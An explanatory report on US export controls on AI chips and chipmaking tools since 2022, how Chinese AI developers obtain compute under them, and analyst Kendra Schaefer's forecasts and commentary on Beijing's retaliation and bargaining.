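# Kendra Schaefer on US Semiconductor Export Controls and China's Response

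## The 2022 and 2023 chip controls and Schaefer's commentary on them

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a listed item abroad, or to listed buyers, without a government licence. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The leading supplier is the American company Nvidia. BIS cited China's military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and has since revised them repeatedly, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

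Kendra Schaefer is an analyst who follows China's response to the chip controls. She has been in China since 2002, according to the Hinrich Foundation's profile *Kendra Schaefer*, and is a partner at Trivium China, a Beijing consultancy, where she leads research on technology policy. Her team briefs investors, companies and governments, mostly on Chinese regulation and state technology projects. Her expertise is therefore more in how Beijing makes policy than in how chips work. Trivium's clients probably include firms with money at stake in the controls.

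### The October 2022 rule

The rule's three parts limited AI chips, chipmaking equipment, and the help US persons may give to Chinese chip factories.

For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score 4,800 or more for processing power. To get the score, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations that the chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. This puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since shorter numbers are quicker to process. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. (The threshold of 300 trillion in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*,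 an analysis from a Washington think tank, is right for 16 bits only.)

The controls included a condition on data exchange because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the test rested on the assumption that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to network many processors together. Companies could still export chips to China that were fast individually but slow to exchange data with each other, such as those in games consoles.

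BIS reviewed licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so the requirement amounted to a ban. It also applied to many chips made outside the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to products made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory depends on US machines, so a Chinese designer could not get round the ban by ordering an equivalent chip from Taiwan.

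Alongside the chip limits, BIS required licences for parts going into any supercomputer in China above a threshold of 100 petaflops at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet. It also cut off 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, from a wider range of foreign-made goods. All 28 were already on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US items.

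The equipment limits worked partly by machine and partly by customer. BIS listed certain machines that nobody could ship to China without a licence. In addition, a seller needed a licence for anything at all under US export law, spare parts included, if the seller knew that it was going to a factory in China that made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the agency's press summary, gives the levels at which a factory counted as advanced:

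- logic chips, meaning processors, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS reviewed licence applications for Chinese-owned factories under a presumption of denial and those for multinationals' factories case by case. Sellers also needed a licence for components that would help China build its own chipmaking machines.

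These levels covered production that China already had. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, was running a production line at 14 nanometres, a level Intel had reached in 2014, and CSIS read the rule as an attempt to put that line out of business. Earlier US policy had tried to keep China about two generations behind, but this rule tried to reduce its existing capability.

The limits on US persons applied even to goods that US export law does not cover, which can include machines made in other countries. US citizens, permanent residents and companies now needed a licence to ship such goods to advanced chip factories in China, arrange the shipment or maintain the equipment. The limit on maintenance mattered because chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's staff. BIS brought these limits into force on 12 October 2022, five days after the equipment controls and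 nine days before the chip controls. Companies and universities complained that they could not tell what counted as "support", and in 2023 BIS exempted clerical work and published research.

### What October 2023 changed

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions of the 2022 test. By Nvidia's specifications, it performed 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

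Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing power and its score of 4,992. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without one. The A800 is a downgraded chip, meaning one that its maker redesigns to fall just below a US limit in order to keep its Chinese customers. Nvidia also downgraded the newer H100 to make the H800, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek later used for its language model.

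The slower link was a small sacrifice. BIS concluded within a year that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and on 17 October 2023 it announced a new test without the link condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two measures instead:

- **Total processing performance** is the 2022 score with a clearer definition: trillions of operations per second times bit length, at whichever bit length gives the highest result.
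- **Performance density** is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that does the computing. Separate stacks of memory do not count towards the area.

Density solved a practical problem for BIS. A threshold of 4,800 alone let a buyer replace one large chip with several small ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that simply lowering the line to 1,600 would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which officials had no wish to control. Newer manufacturing fits more computing into each square millimetre, so density separates modern chips from old ones. For data-centre chips the limits became:

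| Total processing performance | Performance density | What a seller to China needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a full licence, which BIS will usually refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a full licence, which BIS will usually refuse |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

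Chips not designed or marketed for data centres require only advance notice, and only if their total processing performance is 4,800 or more. The rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card.

With the link condition gone, the A800's score of 4,992 put it over the 4,800 threshold. In November 2023 Nvidia announced a replacement, the H20, which is an H100 with fewer working cores. Its reported speed is 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Removing cores lowered both figures because it reduced performance but not area. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice.

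By this calculation, the H20 has less than half the power of the A800, but the calculation leaves out memory. The H20 has fast memory, which suits it to inference, the running of a model after training. Because the rule no longer measured link speed, the H20 could also have a link of 900 gigabytes per second, faster than the A100's. A developer serving a finished model to many users therefore lost much less than the score suggests.

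BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to make resale to China harder. The licence requirement now also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia and would judge a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany on its merits. Contract chipmakers now had to investigate any customer whose design combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A companion rule revised the equipment limits. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) described the package as an effort to curb workarounds, but a Chinese company could still legally rent time on the best chips from a foreign cloud provider.

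### Later US steps

Washington went on changing the rules around these thresholds. The steps up to August 2025 are mostly in the Congressional Research Service's account.

- **2 December 2024:** BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 entities to the Entity List, in a package that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* sets out in full.
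- **15 January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration withdrew in May.
- **April 2025:** the administration stopped sales of the H20 on the ground, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, that they broke the 2022 restrictions on supercomputers.
- **May 2025:** BIS warned that using Ascend chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's, would violate US controls.
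- **May to July 2025:** BIS required licences for selling China electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and test chips, and then dropped the requirement.
- **August 2025:** BIS approved the H20 again, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- **December 2025:** President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

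BIS put the H200 decision into its rules in January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half the volume of equivalent shipments to US users. The Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* gives the new ceiling on total processing performance as 21,000, more than four times the score at which BIS had blocked the A100.

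### Schaefer's record

Schaefer's available comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules date from well after the rules were released. Her firm, Trivium China, was writing about the 2022 rules within weeks. Its newsletter item *Collateral damage* (2022), dated 31 October, discussed clarifications that BIS had published the previous Friday. The item has no byline, so it counts as the firm's work rather than hers.

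Schaefer's own analysis is mainly in one paper and two podcast interviews. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer 2024), published on 27 June 2024, gives the joint views of Schaefer and Paul Triolo, who is also a consultant on Chinese technology policy. It surveys a field of about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models and draws on what Triolo and Schaefer describe as extensive discussions with AI companies in China. Schaefer gave the first interview in late May 2025, some weeks after Washington had stopped sales of the H20. She recorded the second on 31 July 2025, when Washington had just agreed to let sales resume. Both interviews are available as long transcripts, and in them she speaks only for herself.

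By June 2024, the first rule was 20 months old and Nvidia had already redesigned its products for China twice, so Schaefer's account of how companies adapted to the two rules is hindsight and doesn't show that she could predict their response. Her forecasts of what would happen next can be checked against later events.

In the paper, Triolo and Schaefer expected the October 2023 rule to become a bigger problem for Chinese AI developers over time. They thought stockpiles and domestic chips would give developers enough compute, meaning computing capacity for training and running AI models, for another 12 to 18 months. After that, the lack of a reliable supply would begin to affect them. They were also unenthusiastic about the H20, writing that Nvidia had cut its performance so far that Huawei's Ascend chips beat it on some benchmarks and large Chinese buyers were losing interest. Less than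 a year later, the US government considered the H20 useful enough to China to stop its sale there.

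## How Chinese AI developers get compute under the controls

In their 2024 paper, Triolo and Schaefer described five ways for Chinese developers to cope with the controls. They could use stockpiled chips, buy Nvidia's downgraded ones, rent chips in foreign data centres, rely on small or open models that need less compute, or switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. Triolo and Schaefer saw Huawei as the long-term answer and thought that few companies needed foreign clouds. They did not count on smuggling. Yet smuggled chips and chips used remotely abroad now probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

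### Stockpiled chips

Chinese companies bought A100s before the October 2022 rule, and A800s and H800s before the October 2023 rule. They also had H100s. Nvidia began shipping that chip only in 2022, so some may have arrived after the first rule barred them.

Chip stocks were very uneven. Triolo and Schaefer thought that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had enough chips for several years. Start-ups mostly had to rent from these platforms, and by one estimate in the paper their contract prices had risen by 50 percent since the summer of 2023. Yang Zhilin, founder of the start-up Moonshot AI, recalled a period when the price of GPU access changed every day. The platforms were also probably reserving capacity for their own models and for start-ups they had invested in.

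Triolo and Schaefer forecast that the industry as a whole would have an adequate supply of compute for 12 to 18 months, a period that ended in the second half of 2025. They expected the supply to be enough for most models, particularly smaller ones, and this forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek released V3 and R1, which came close to the best American models. IFP reports that DeepSeek trained them largely on H800s and H20s.

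It is harder to tell when the predicted shortage began. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours the controls, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. This fits the forecast, but rising rental prices show that start-ups were already short of chips in 2024. Chips also kept arriving by other routes throughout 2025, so it is unknown how long the stockpiles alone would have lasted.

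### Downgraded chips

Any Chinese company not under separate sanctions could buy an H20 until April 2025. Triolo and Schaefer reported waning interest in the chip, which was a fair description of early 2024 but was out of date within two weeks of publication. Wu (2024), in *Nvidia set to make $12B from AI chip sales in China*, reported on 9 July that buyers were at first indifferent to the H20 because of its cost and performance. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance then returned to it because Huawei could not supply enough chips.

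Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Demand rose again after DeepSeek's success. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA. The US ban in April cut those deliveries short. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, which is about 1.4 million chips at Wu's price of $12,000 to $13,000 each.

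Triolo and Schaefer were right that Ascend chips beat the H20 on some measures. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, put the H20's arithmetic speed at a seventh of the H100's. But the H20 can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, against 3.2 for Huawei's later Ascend 910C. A model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed after training. Heim argued that the H20 had become more useful since its launch because of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, but these became common only after the paper appeared. The supply problem was easier to foresee, since the paper itself mentioned Huawei's trouble in raising production.

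Legal imports have been much smaller since the ban, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases after Washington let H20 sales resume. The stronger H200 has so far made little difference. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered about two million in January 2026. In May the US Commerce Department cleared around ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. ByteDance and Tencent each received their first 10,000 or so in the summer, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. An H200 has over six times the processing power of an H20, so these chips provide roughly a quarter of the processing power of the H20s shipped in 2024.

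### Foreign clouds

A company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. This was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers report which customers were training large models on their machines.

Triolo and Schaefer expected the proposal to leave the "overwhelming majority" of Chinese companies unaffected. Most used existing models and did not train large ones, the big platforms had their own data centres, and start-ups would rent from those platforms before turning to Amazon or Google.

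The big platforms became major customers of foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found solid evidence that Chinese companies lease chips in third countries, and judged that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have relied mainly on remote access. Schaefer's firm, Trivium China, covered one of the largest cases in *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was assembling more than $2.5 billion worth of Blackwell systems through a Singaporean provider. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, so renting gave ByteDance better chips than it could legally import.

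On 19 November 2026 BIS issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 17 February 2027 as the deadline for getting a licence or cutting off access. SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled. It thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running finished models abroad, which would increase their need for chips at home.

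### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips reach mainland China without the required US licence. Selling them is legal inside China, so the market is fairly open, though prices are well above Nvidia's.

The earliest of the main estimates of smuggled chips, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is about 140,000 for 2024. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period up to the end of 2025 and measures computing power instead of counting chips, using the arithmetic capacity of one H100 as its unit. It estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would be about a third of the compute inside China.

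Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations describe cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result was about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers that reporters had found by the likely sales of each, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000.

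The detection rate is largely a guess, drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. About half of the total from known cases comes from one US indictment over servers made by Supermicro, and well over a third comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in an audit in late 2025, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

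SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. The firm compares the GPUs leaving the countries that make them with those installed in known data centres outside China, and finds far too few installed to account for the shipments. Much of this data is private, but the firm also uses public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China.

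That ratio shows that servers reach China indirectly, but many of them could be ordinary, unrestricted machines. China records imports by where they were made and Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Prices are better evidence that some of the servers are restricted. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more for the year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

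Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt per chip. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips. The gap is smaller than it looks, because SemiAnalysis's figure also covers most of 2026 and a modern chip with its cooling and networking can draw more than a kilowatt.

There is also direct evidence that the newest chips have reached China, though it gives little indication of how many. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of GB300s, a Blackwell product, to a Chinese data centre. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell hardware in Chinese AI models.

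### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei designs Ascend chips and SMIC manufactures them. Huawei runs them in its own cloud and sells them to other companies, sometimes in systems with a model already installed. In 2024 the start-up Zhipu AI offered eight Ascend 910s with one of its models for $250,000 a year. Triolo and Schaefer cited reports of demand for more than a million chips, but SMIC was struggling with its yield, the share of its chips that work, at 7 nanometres.

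SMIC has difficulty because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chipmakers use to print their finest patterns. It ordered one, but the Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked the delivery. SMIC gets similar results from older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. The larger a chip is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. In a mid-2026 interview, AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, two years after the paper, Schaefer's co-author put SMIC's yield (the share of chips that work) at over 90 percent for smartphone chips and much lower for larger AI chips.

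Huawei's output has still grown. Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But the US Commerce Department put the 2025 figure at 200,000, which Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, thought was about right. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as Huawei's own production, since a teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea.

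Memory is now a tighter limit than SMIC's factories. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units before the US ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. In November no Chinese maker was yet producing it in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much this matters:

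| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Triolo and Schaefer had noted in passing that Huawei would need more advanced memory, but they treated SMIC as the main obstacle.

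Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C has about 60 percent of the H100's performance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The 950DT, which comes four years after the H100, has about half the H100's arithmetic speed and similar memory speed. Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon in the 950 than in the 910C, probably to improve yields. It makes up some of the performance gap by linking hundreds or thousands of chips into one system. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

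Software is a further obstacle. Triolo and Schaefer warned that developers find it painful to leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and that the specifications of Huawei's Ascend chips could be misleading on paper. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei is the main legal supplier in China. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), which is plausible given how few of Nvidia's H200s have arrived. According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand.

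### Smaller models and open models

A developer short of chips can train a smaller model or adapt an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training a new one, so almost any company could do it. In 2024 many Chinese companies were building on Llama, from the US company Meta. Triolo and Schaefer thought that open-source tools were probably the "only way to stay competitive" for Chinese developers of language models. They thought the main risk was that Meta, Google and the French company Mistral might stop publishing their best models. Beijing might also restrict the use of foreign models. They saw no clear Chinese counterpart to Meta, although they reported Alibaba's claim that its open model Qwen2 beat Llama-3 in mathematics and coding.

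This part of the forecast turned out to be the least accurate. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Triolo himself now counts DeepSeek and Zhipu among the world's top four AI labs, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-2026 he discussed reports that Beijing might restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models, though he thought talks on this were still preliminary.

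Triolo and Schaefer expected scarcity to push Chinese developers towards models that need fewer chips, and DeepSeek became known for its efficiency. But its popularity led Chinese companies to buy more H20s, because serving more users takes more compute. Chinese developers also still rely on American hardware despite the success of their models. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes the filings.

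## How Beijing retaliates and bargains

The Chinese government answered the controls with restrictions of its own while Chinese companies looked for other ways to get chips. Most of the restrictions came from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's export controls and negotiates trade. Schaefer gave her view of this retaliation in Trivium China's *Weaponizing supply chains*, the podcast interview of late May 2025. She spoke alongside Ether Yin, Trivium's head of policy research, and the host, Trivium co-founder Andrew Polk.

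### Schaefer's model

Schaefer called Beijing's method "Pavlovian training". China answers each US step with an equal and opposite one, so that Washington learns what will happen if it repeats the step. If Washington backs down, so does Beijing. The Geneva agreement of May 2025 fits this pattern in the China scholar Graham Webster's account, which Schaefer quoted. Trump retreated on tariffs, and Beijing promised to remove its retaliatory measures.

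Schaefer says Beijing also holds back when it retaliates. It chooses a US company with symbolic value, avoids hitting it too hard, and leaves it a way to regain favour, such as investing more in China. Beijing was cautious partly because it did not want to lose future American investment.

Schaefer thought the training had failed because nobody in Washington recognised it as training. Polk added that the two governments misread each other, because Beijing believes a proportionate reply leaves the level of conflict unchanged, while Washington counts any retaliation as escalation. Schaefer agreed and found it odd that Beijing kept using the method, but she saw no sign that it was about to stop.

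Retaliation also gives a country little leverage if the other side refuses to negotiate. Under Biden, Schaefer said, Washington treated export controls as a national security matter, separate from trade and not negotiable, and she would never have predicted talks about them. Under Trump almost everything was negotiable, and she suspected that Xi Jinping took less offence at Trump's methods because Beijing uses similar ones. She admitted that this might be naive, but the administration later relaxed several controls, including those on Nvidia's H20 and H200.

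Schaefer was more worried about BIS's warning, earlier in May, against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The warning applied to companies worldwide, and it implied that even a Chinese company might need Washington's permission to use another Chinese company's chips, which she found "quite shocking". It was only guidance, and she could not tell whether BIS wanted leverage in the trade talks or was preparing a formal rule. She thought such a rule could end Beijing's restraint, because China could neither accept it nor negotiate it away.

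### The EDA restrictions of May 2025

The podcast responded to news that BIS had sent letters telling suppliers of EDA (chip-design) software to stop selling to China. The New York Times reported that Washington had also suspended some sales of jet-engine technology, chemicals and machinery in response to Chinese limits on critical minerals.

China has tried for 10 to 15 years to make its own EDA software, with little success despite its strong software industry. Schaefer gave several reasons. The software has to simulate how the billions of transistors in a modern chip affect one another, and its developers need to understand semiconductor physics and advanced mathematics as well as programming. Research is also expensive. Schaefer had read that Cadence, a leading US supplier, spends 40 percent of its revenue on it. New suppliers also struggle to win customers, because chip design companies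 hire people who know a particular tool and build their whole process around it.

Schaefer estimated from memory that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese market. Empyrean and a handful of other Chinese companies share the rest. The Securities Times, a Chinese newspaper, had reported that domestic suppliers could easily take over the foreign share. Schaefer agreed that a ban would help them grow, but said they were still well behind.

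How soon a ban would hurt depended on how customers received the software. Companies with copies installed on their own computers could keep using them for a long time and would have no urgent reason to switch, while companies with cloud subscriptions could lose access at once. Losing access might send them to Chinese suppliers immediately, but it would badly disrupt their design work. Schaefer did not know which arrangement was more common.

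Yin did most of the forecasting. He expected Beijing to wait for official confirmation and then probably retaliate, and he went through four options:

- **Blocking a merger.** Synopsys needed approval from China's market regulator to buy Ansys, another US software company. Yin thought this was the likeliest target. The regulator could reject the deal, let the deadline pass, or offer approval in exchange for lifting the restrictions.
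- **Tightening rare earth licences.** Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Yin expected Beijing to make licences harder for US companies to get and not to control more metals, which would have hurt buyers everywhere.
- **Blacklisting the three suppliers.** This would stop them from selling to China, which Washington had already done.
- **Opening an antitrust case.** This would be difficult, because none of the three has a monopoly on its own.

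He also thought that the tariff truce would survive, because China's economy needed low tariffs, but that a wider agreement would become harder to reach.

Schaefer's forecast of China's retaliation depended on what Washington wanted. If BIS was seeking leverage, she expected China to "double down on critical minerals" and the two sides to keep imposing restrictions on each other until they returned to serious talks. If Washington meant to keep the controls permanently and extend them to more software and to Ascend chips, she thought the retaliation "could be quite extreme".

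BIS dropped the restrictions by July, which fits her first case. China's regulator conditionally approved the Synopsys merger the same month. The timing suggests that the merger may have been part of the bargaining, as Yin expected. The restrictions ended too soon to show how quickly Chinese chip designers would have run into trouble.

### The H20 and location tracking

Washington agreed in July 2025 to lift its April ban on the H20, but Beijing did not react as though it had been bargaining for the chip. China's Ministry of Commerce stated that the US had acted unilaterally. In Trivium China's *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, an interview of 31 July, Schaefer said she found the statement "rather bizarre" because it implied that China had never asked for the change. News broke on the day of the interview that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had summoned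 Nvidia over possible security problems in the H20.

Schaefer suggested two explanations. Beijing might not have wanted the chips, because the shortage had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own, and new supplies from Nvidia would weaken that effort. Or it might have objected to the procedure, because Washington had chosen a concession by itself and would now expect something in return. She stressed that she had no inside knowledge of the talks.

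Polk raised a rival explanation, that China's rare earth controls had forced Washington to yield. Schaefer thought the evidence was against it, because it assumed that Chinese negotiators had offered rare earths in return for the H20, and MOFCOM's statement suggested they had not.

This is a weak argument. MOFCOM had a reason to deny asking for the H20, since China would then owe nothing in return. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said in July that the H20 was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. And the shortage of rare earths could have made Washington more accommodating even if nobody in Beijing had mentioned the chip. Schaefer's suggestion that Beijing did not want the chips is better supported, because Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying them. The companies themselves had been eager to buy them before the ban.

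The summons was probably also related to location tracking. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told US agencies to explore with industry how advanced AI chips could report their location. Location reports would help BIS catch smugglers because officials would know if delivered chips never came online, or came online in the wrong country, without investigating every sale.

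Schaefer saw the appeal of tracking chips but thought China would be a "hard sell". The US had spent five years worrying about hidden access in Huawei equipment, TikTok, and Chinese cars and port cranes, and had passed laws to remove Chinese hardware from its critical infrastructure. It was now proposing to put trackers in China's critical infrastructure. Polk doubted that even allies would accept chips that Washington could switch off remotely, and Schaefer agreed, although the passage she read from the plan mentions only location tracking, not remote shutdown. Her objection also points to a conflict within US policy, because the plan aimed to sell China more chips, but tracking would give Beijing a security reason to refuse them.

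### Mineral controls in 2024 and 2025

Minerals are the best test of Schaefer's model because China's retaliation has done the most damage there. For the first two years, however, Beijing did much less to the US than the US had done to China. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* described the reaction of October 2022 as "surprisingly muted", partly because the Communist Party was holding its congress. China then complained to the World Trade Organization. By spring 2023 it was also delaying or blocking nearly all mergers involving US chip companies, and had opened a security review of the memory maker Micron, according to CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. CSIS thought Beijing was holding back from restricting rare earths because it expected this to do more harm than good.

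That changed after BIS issued new memory and equipment controls on December 2, 2024. Within 24 hours, MOFCOM banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and "superhard" materials that have military as well as civilian uses. It also tightened its checks on graphite and forbade buyers in other countries to pass the banned materials on to Americans. In Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*, Polk and the firm's minerals specialist, Cory Combs, called this "a marked change".

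The speed of the reply and its focus on the US fit Schaefer's model, but Beijing had prepared the reply well in advance. Polk and Combs noted that China had begun requiring exporters to report rare earth shipments in November 2023 and had recently updated its export control law. They were unsure whether the new US rules had crossed a line or had just given Beijing a good opportunity to warn the incoming Trump administration.

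The bans were also hard to predict from outside. Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that many of China's announcements had surprised the affected companies. This may help explain why the training failed, since Washington had little chance to learn a rule that Beijing suddenly applied after not following it for two years.

China's retaliation broadened in 2025. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* distinguishes controls aimed at the US, such as those on gallium, from those that require a licence for every country, such as those on tungsten and indium. It describes China's retaliation since Trump's re-election as "escalating and asymmetrical", which fits poorly with Schaefer's phrase "equal and opposite".

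The rare earth controls of October 2025 went furthest. They applied outside China and, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, threatened to cut off foreign makers of magnets and semiconductors that did not meet China's conditions on end users. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Beijing could therefore present its controls as a reply, but they affected manufacturers all over the world, many of them in countries that had no part in the dispute.

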